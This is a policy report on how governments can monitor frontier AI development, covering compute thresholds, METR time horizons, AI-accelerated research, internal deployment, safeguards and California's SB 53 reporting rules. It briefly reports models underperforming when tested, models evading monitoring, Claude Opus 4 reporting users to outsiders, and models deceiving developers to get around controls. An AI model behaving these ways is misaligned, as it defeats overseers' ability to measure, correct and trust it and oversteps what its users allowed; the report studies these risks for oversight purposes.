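# Monitoring high-risk AI development: gaps in institutional capacity and proposals to fill them

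## What it takes to monitor AI development

Monitoring AI development means continuously collecting and interpreting information about what the most capable AI models can do, how fast that is changing, whether safeguards are keeping up, and how people use the models. Governments want this information because a handful of private companies build the models, while governments are responsible for preventing some of the things the models could make easier, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or work on biological weapons. The most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the systems built on them, are called frontier AI. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in chemistry.

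### Where the knowledge sits

A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. It runs vast amounts of text and other data through a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers until the network predicts the data well, then trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems in steps and refuse certain requests. Staff test the result, often use it inside the company for a while (internal deployment), and decide whether and how to release it. Laws usually define these companies by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and often also by revenue.

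Few outsiders can afford to train a leading AI model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Nuclear technology came out of government laboratories and the early internet out of a Pentagon research agency, so the state employed people who understood them. It mostly doesn't employ the people who understand AI. Private companies own almost 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

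Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only some of this. They have respectable reasons for withholding the rest, including trade secrets and security. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the dataset was built, and the company cited both competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a paper on government monitoring from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, accepts that such reasons can be good but points out that the company still chooses what to disclose. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies also hold internal systems more capable than anything they sell. A government that studies only products on the market therefore learns about the most capable systems after a delay, and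 only the developers know how long that delay is.

"High-risk development" means building AI models that may have dangerous abilities or act outside their developer's control. A new frontier model can be dangerous before anyone has built a product on it. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, uses "high-risk system" differently, to describe applications such as software that screens job applicants, which can qualify even if it runs on a decade-old technique. The Act places separate duties on general-purpose models, covering transparency, copyright and safety.

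### Monitoring and its neighbours

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) provides the usual definitions. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is continuing to measure it over time so that changes become visible. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the measurements need a common format. Numbers that people gathered in different ways can't be compared to establish a trend.

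An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition to illustrate the difference between periodic audits and continuous monitoring. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types. A year later, the US standards institute, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and published some 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. Both audits were thorough, but their results went out of date as soon as the companies updated their software. Monitoring would have meant running such tests continuously to track whether the performance gaps between groups widened or closed.

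Monitoring can happen without a rule, whereas enforcement means holding a company to one. Incident response begins once something has gone wrong and aims to contain the damage. It has its own manuals, and NIST now lists one on incident readiness during the training and evaluation of AI models. In practice, these activities inform each other. Much of the information used in monitoring comes from evaluations, and a badly handled incident tends to reveal gaps in monitoring.

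### From signal to decision

Any monitoring system has four steps: a signal exists, someone collects it, someone interprets it, and someone decides what to do. Writers on AI monitoring most often compare it to inflation statistics, where everyone knows who is responsible for each step. Shops set prices, statisticians collect thousands of them and combine them into one figure, economists debate what the figure means, and a central bank decides whether to change interest rates.

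A case from virology shows how much less settled this is for AI. Researchers built a test of whether a model can troubleshoot difficult laboratory problems, a skill that could also help someone make a weapon. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, outperformed 43 percent of expert virologists on the test, and that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent in 2025. Most virologists surveyed had expected no model to beat a top team until after 2030. A signal existed because researchers had built the test, and it was easy to collect because the scores were public.

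Interpreting the results is harder. A high score on troubleshooting questions may or may not mean that a novice could produce a pathogen. Settling that requires virologists and people with access to classified knowledge of weapons programmes. A government must then decide how to respond. It could pay for more biodefence, press the developer for stronger safeguards or do nothing, but the office that understands the score rarely controls any of those choices.

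A chain like this can fail even when it starts with excellent information. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded that the US government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but the agencies that held pieces of it had not put them together. Whittlestone and Clark worried about a less dramatic failure of the same kind, in which a government funds a measurement body that never quite connects with the officials who make policy.

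### Density, capacity and powers

Monitoring high-risk AI development requires technical capacity, monitoring powers and institutional density. Technical capacity is the staff, money, computing power and model access that a body needs to interpret the information it receives. Monitoring powers are the legal authority to demand information, enter premises, test models, and publish or act on the results. Institutional density is how many bodies have a relevant mandate and how closely they are linked.

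Three government bodies come up constantly in this field:

- CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's body for testing and studying frontier AI.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

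The American name stands for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

The term "density" comes from the study of international relations. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) described the "rising density" of international institutions, using the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes as its example. For most of history nobody owned them. By the end of the twentieth century at least five clusters of international agreements covered them, made in separate places for plant breeding, agriculture, crop research, trade and biodiversity. Raustiala and Victor called such a set of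 partly overlapping institutions without a hierarchy a regime complex. They expected governments to take each issue to whichever forum suited them. They also expected rules written by different negotiators on different timetables to contradict each other, and diplomats to cover the contradictions with vague wording, leaving whoever applied the rules to resolve them. Pratt (2019) likewise describes a dense network of institutions competing for authority over the same subject.

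In this literature, density is a descriptive term, and it often describes a problem. Anyone who treats it as an asset in AI monitoring has to mean something more specific, that several bodies see different parts of AI development and share what they see. AI governance has no agreed measure of that. Counting bodies can mislead badly, because a worse system may have more of them. Before 1958, several US agencies and the military shared responsibility for aviation safety. Egan and colleagues describe the result as bureaucratic conflict and weak enforcement, which eased once the Federal Aviation Administration took over.

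### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should build a standing capacity to monitor AI development goes back to Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, itself an AI developer. They argued that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased language software had each taken governments by surprise despite years of public research, and that convening experts after the fact was too slow. AI researchers were already producing plenty of usable data, including test scores, open papers and public code, but no government was reading it systematically.

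They proposed that governments monitor both the behaviour and effects of AI systems already in use and the emergence of new capabilities. A government could follow new capabilities through publication counts, scores on standard tests, and research inputs such as computing power, data, money and talent. They suggested, for example, tracking scores on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, alongside scores on harder variants that researchers have built from pictures current systems get wrong. This would show, at almost no cost, whether reliability was keeping pace with raw ability.

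Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, government would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools in-house, while universities and contractors did part of the work. They thought the in-house staff might be as valuable as the data. They listed six uses for monitoring: checking deployed systems against regulation, ranking systems so that companies compete to behave well, strengthening impact assessments, comparing countries, directing research funding, and giving early warning. Early warning is the use closest to monitoring frontier AI, and their main example is tracking computing power. Language models become more capable with more training compute, so anyone using a great deal of it is probably building something important.

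In a footnote, the paper limits governments to analysing what is commercially available and says they would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get. It allows elsewhere that companies might share confidential information about security threats, but the basic design relies on public evidence. That was a reasonable way to win support in 2021, but it is poorly suited to the present because companies now keep their strongest models in-house for a time before releasing them to customers. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute went further by suggesting voluntary or statutory sharing of commercially sensitive information and asking that developers tell the British government when they begin large training runs.

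### What institutions struggle with

Bengio and colleagues name ten obstacles to managing AI risk and sort them into gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They recommend no policies. More than 100 experts advised them, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

The main institutional problem is speed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years, and rules can become outdated in the meantime. For example, legal thresholds based on training compute do not account for the better results developers have learned to get by using more computing power when a model answers a question. Some public institutions also struggle to build enough technical skill to engage with the research at all. Many products in healthcare,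 finance and education rely on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them, while each regulator sees only its own sector. A model may also cause harm in a different country from the one where it was trained. International coordination would help with that, though Bengio and colleagues note that it reduces countries' sovereignty and room to experiment.

The scientific gaps also matter because they affect the measurements that monitoring relies on. In experiments, models have sometimes performed below their real ability when tested. An agency with full access, good staff and strong powers could therefore still get inaccurate results.

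Egan and colleagues respond to similar concerns with a programme for the US federal government based on three capacities. Situational awareness, the ability to detect, analyse and understand emerging capabilities and risks, covers the collection and interpretation steps of the chain. Policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly in light of that understanding, covers the decision step. Incident response, the ability to contain a serious AI-related incident and learn from it, is needed when the other steps have been too slow.

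Egan and colleagues base their case for agility on how much faster AI advances than regulation. An ordinary federal regulation can take two to three years from proposal to final form. In the 180 days between President Trump's executive order on AI in January 2025 and the action plan it commissioned, the time horizon of the leading models (the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts) nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues wrote for an administration that distrusts regulation, and their proposals reflect that. They present risk management as protection for America's lead, and they ask for a plan for compulsory reporting in case voluntary sharing fails, rather than for the requirement itself.

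### Waiting for harm

Many people think even this goes too far. They argue that developers understand their models far better than any agency will, so government should rely on that knowledge and intervene only after harm has occurred. In their view, rules based on forecasts are likely to target the wrong problems and are hard to remove. In early 2023, for example, more than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and colleagues, who do not oppose oversight, think complying would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the EU AI Act alone could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by 15 percent.

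Much of this is now White House policy. On September 29, 2026, President Trump said that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). The same day, he and the heads of the leading companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, and he plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Competition with China is a large part of the reasoning. The government's own testers, however, work to a slightly different standard. The page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This standard doesn't require that harm has already occurred, since a test can show that a model can break into a power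 company's network before anyone has used it to do so.

The argument against waiting for harm is that governments need time to prepare. Many useful responses, such as hardening utilities' networks or expanding biodefence, do not involve AI models and cannot be completed in a week. Egan and colleagues add that an ability which first emerges in a frontier model reliably appears soon afterwards in cheaper models and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled. A government therefore has to prepare between the time a developer first sees a dangerous capability and the time that capability becomes generally available. If it waits for harm, it will not know that this period has begun.

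This is a strong argument for monitoring but a weaker one for restrictions. It provides no way to tell which forecasts will come true, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting can leave people exposed. Even a government that would act only on proven harm needs someone who can recognise the harm and trace it to a model, which is difficult when the damage is diffuse and the company holds the evidence.

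It remains disputed whether companies will keep volunteering information once doing so harms their interests. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have routinely given government testers early access to their flagship models. But Anthropic was criticised after disclosing that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes try to report its users' misconduct to outsiders, although later tests found the same behaviour in competitors' models. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on any weapons-related assessments. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its systems can do, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish the fuller safety evaluation.

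## The measurements that would show a dangerous trend

A government that wants to use the months between a developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability has to choose what to watch. The options are training compute, capability tests, time horizons, AI R&D automation (the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI), internal deployment and the state of safeguards. They differ a good deal in who holds the data and how much warning they give, and all of them can mislead.

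### Training compute

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, but in practice manage 40 percent of that, together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The developer knows roughly what the total will be before the run starts, and the owner of the data centre can estimate it. Because this figure is available before the model exists, it gives more notice than any other indicator, which is a large part of its appeal as a legal threshold.

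But the number of operations is only a stand-in for ability, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 at the slow rate (10^26 divided by 3^2, or 9) and about 2.8 × 10^22 at the fast rate (10^26 divided by 60^2, or 3,600). Using the chips described above, a company could then train the model in about a month with 10,000 chips at the slow rate, or in eight days with 100 chips at the fast rate.

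A threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the model in both cases. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but after two years the two estimates of where it should be differ 400-fold, and each cut brings in more small companies and universities whose models are harmless. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues that controlling compute would stop working altogether if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Thresholds are better suited to identifying this year's leading developers, because the most advanced new models still come from enormous training runs, but they are bad at catching developers who later reproduce those results with less compute.

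Thresholds also miss the compute that developers use when a model runs. A model below a threshold may match one above it if it has enough compute to work through a problem at length. Barnett thinks this is partly manageable, since dangerous amounts of such use may require large clusters that a government would be watching anyway. It also makes outside testing harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. Even if that is a hundred times too high, an outside body testing with a modest compute budget will see less than the model can do.

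In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to the model itself, called "loss", which is how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own curve and his reservations.

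Kaplan's main caveat about using loss is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of his article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A cap on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss in its own way, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the numbers.

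The loss of OpenAI's models recently broke with its earlier trend, while two composite measures of capability did not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offers this only as a hypothesis. An agency that used loss to trigger alarms would now have to decide whether this alarm was real.

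### Capability tests

Tests measure a model's abilities directly. Anyone can test a public model, but only the developer and the testers it invites can test an unreleased one, so the developer sees signs of a dangerous ability first. Those signs appear earlier if someone has already built the right test, as researchers had for virology.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the US research organisation RAND, reports that leading AI tests often saturate within two years. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the trend line flattens while their abilities keep rising. Questions also leak into training data, and developers optimise for the tests that buyers look at. Harder replacements take more work. If a test has fifty tasks that each take a person 32 hours, having two people attempt every task takes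 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of one person's working time.

There is also a bias in what people choose to test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which also makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the speed-up may not extend to other work. For a monitoring agency, this probably means that tests give better warning of some dangers than of others. It is easy to establish whether a model broke into a test network, for example, but the virology scores did not settle how great the real danger was.

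### Time horizons

The time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI capability on a scale with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, introduced it. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that assumes the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It reflects how hard a task is for a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

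The scale has no upper limit, but the supply of long tasks is limited. The collection METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR soon afterwards estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older ones. Estimates were least certain for the newest models, which are the ones a government would care about.

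METR's update of November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Changing the tasks kept the measurement usable but made new results harder to compare with earlier ones. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and by March she thought that much too low. The November figure is close to her original guess, but METR obtained it on harder tasks, so we can't use it to tell which of her two views was right.

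Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work. A year earlier METR had rated them clearly below the bar on evaluation design, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

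*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and this untested bias could change the doubling time as well.

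Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises the more basic question of what a doubling means. He refitted the data for 26 models without METR's straight-line assumption. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

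The most serious challenge comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on tasks their own employees gave to models. For comparable models at 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's benchmark-based estimate of the frontier for September 1 was 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the ratios he gives yields about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

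That gap is very large, though the reliability standard explains part of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours. At 50 percent reliability, then, their time horizon on real work is a few hours. Critics have also told Naam that some tasks employees hand over may be impossible, which would make the internal figures unfairly low. Still, his evidence covers the work that monitors care about, whereas METR's covers tasks that are easy to grade. METR's trend is a better guide to how fast models are changing than to what they can be trusted to do alone.

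### What a delay costs

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold over a 12-month budget cycle and 32-fold over 18 months. The middle column of the table assumes a doubling every seven months, close to the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Where a 27-hour horizon would stand at the faster pace |
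|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold | 270 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold | 860 hours |
| 24 months | 102-fold | 11-fold | 2,700 hours |

Small errors in the doubling time compound. Moving it 10 percent in either direction, about the most that ErnestScribbler's variations produced, puts the 12-month factor anywhere from 8 to 13. Risk needn't rise in proportion to task length, so a tenfold increase in task length in a year doesn't imply a tenfold increase in danger. The calculation is more useful for planning. An agency that asks this autumn for money to test models next autumn should expect those models to do quite different work from the ones in its application. An ordinary US federal regulation can take up to three years, which is longer than the table covers.

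### AI doing AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, every other trend may accelerate. Sarma and colleagues call this speedup the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. It can appear before better models do, because the research has to happen first. AI companies hold almost all the data and have recently started to publish some of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The paper's November sequel sorts measures into inputs such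 as agent usage, process measures such as researchers' own views, and outputs such as lines of code, experiments and capability scores.

Inputs to AI research are easy to count but also easy to overinterpret. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, which is a sign of enthusiasm more than progress. OpenAI warns that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures. For example, if AI makes half of a research project ten times faster and doesn't change the other half, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. This is a practical concern because agents' performance is uneven. OpenAI's agents pass 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

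Experiments can better show whether a new model causes research to speed up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned researchers one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Repeating the experiment with each new model would give governments comparable measurements over time. But the pilot covered one well-defined task and compared a newer model with an older one, so its result doesn't show how much AI research as a whole has sped up.

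The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

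Different ways of analysing the scores give estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has two explanations for that drop: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Readers have little way to tell which is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but it prevents the public from checking METR's conclusion against the best evidence for it.

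### Models that stay inside the company

Trends measured on public models leave out the newest models that developers are using internally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a chart the organisation updates periodically, covers public models. If a developer uses a model for three months before releasing it, and horizons double every 3.6 months, then on release day the company's best system may already have a horizon 1.8 times that of the best public one. Testing time adds to the lag.

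In the METR assessment, for example, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are added, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who relied on released models would still have been debating whether the pace had changed at all.

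A useful record of internal deployment would include when staff first used a model, what it was allowed to do on company systems, and how much compute it used. Developers already have most of this information, and a developer or a law could provide for a government to receive it before any release announcement. An agency can learn little from the number of unreleased models alone, because a company may hold one back out of caution, for lack of chips, or because it is more valuable in-house. How the company uses those models matters more. Barnett notes that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress simply by running, even if its developer never sold it. Even METR's team, which had far more access than outsiders normally get, did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's unreleased models.

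### The state of safeguards

A rise in capability is more worrying when protections do not improve. Developers can measure how often attackers get a model to comply with a forbidden request, what share of agents' actions somebody reviews, and how often monitoring software catches misbehaviour that testers have planted. Relevant measurements also include Anthropic's proposed measure of agent oversight and models' ability to evade monitoring, which oaoage lists among the things Kaplan wants to track, alongside overall capability and the speed-up of research.

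These numbers are hard to interpret. Recorded incidents can rise because protections have got worse or because staff have got better at noticing problems, and they can fall because models behave better or because they have become harder to catch. That last explanation becomes more likely as models improve. Safeguard figures also tend to arrive late, since a defence often looks sound until somebody breaks it. Agencies have no common scale on which to weigh protections against capabilities and calculate the level of danger. Pachocki's plan to tie limits to progress in understanding and monitoring needs something like this, and deciding how much progress is enough would still take judgement.

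### Combining weak signals

Sarma and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough, and propose monitoring infrastructure to track several leading indicators in real time, update quickly and detect whether trends are continuing or breaking. They compare it to quantitative finance, and consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. The inputs would include time horizons, scores on privately held tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Test-makers would add new questions as often as monthly and strictly limit access to some sets. Organisations outside the leading developers would run the tests.

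The developers would still have to track research automation themselves. Sarma and colleagues want standard formats for this now, so that companies could share the results later if coordination became necessary. They recognise that a company might refuse to go first because its figures could help competitors, attract regulation or damage its reputation. Voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments might overcome that reluctance. Their review divides the work among research funders, universities, developers, forecasting platforms and government. This makes good use of existing institutions but leaves open who would notice when two indicators disagreed.

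They also want observable triggers agreed in advance. Two of their examples are AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would prompt decision-makers to revise plans that assume slow progress.

### From a score to a level of risk

The software trigger is set at two working weeks, or 80 hours, but it doesn't specify a success rate or a kind of task, so estimates of when models will reach it can differ by years. Starting from 27 hours, a figure based on a 50 percent success rate on checkable tasks, public models would reach 80 hours in under six months at METR's pace, around May 2027. Starting from the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison, which uses an 80 percent success rate on employees' real work, the same pace would take more than two and a half years, and Naam argues that real-world progress is slower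 than that.

A trigger for research automation has the same weakness. Suppose a company promised stronger protections once AI had doubled the company's pace of progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with four-fifths of the increase due to AI, would put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times. The company could correctly say that this was below the threshold, even though a critic could correctly reply that the uncertainty range easily included 2.

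Agreeing on a measurement would not settle how large the risk is. For a weapons-related ability, someone has to estimate who would use the model, what else they would need and which defences would stop them. For loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it, there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A threshold substitutes for that missing estimate, but it may not match the danger it was meant to mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The reviewers could not reach a firmer conclusion about the threshold, even with a private version of the risk report and extensive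 internal data.

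## What developers must report to governments

Developers hold most of the figures that a monitoring agency would want, and they share them either voluntarily or because a law requires it. A reporting law has to specify who must report, what triggers a report, what it must contain, when it is due, who receives it, and what the recipient may then do. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's covers more models than either. The US federal government also used to require developers to report.

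### The federal rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a finished model), how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave.

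In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring companies to report every quarter what they planned for the next six months, and then to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department never finalized the regulation, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The reporting duty in Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but parts of it survive in state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the high compute thresholds in American state bills to the order. California's law does not require advance notice of training runs, which was probably the order's most useful feature for monitoring.

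### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Under the law, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must meet additional requirements.

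Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments and describe any part outsiders played in them. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a company can put this information in its system card, the technical description that leading developers already publish with a new model.

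Large developers also report privately to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. They send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the law. This is the only part of SB 53 that gives the state regular information about models that companies have not released.

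Developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the authorities. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
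- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after serious harm has occurred. The fourth can apply earlier, but the developer has to judge whether the model deceived it and whether the episode raised the risk of catastrophe.

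An incident report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Cal OES and the attorney general may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised summaries each year. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

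### New York and the European Union

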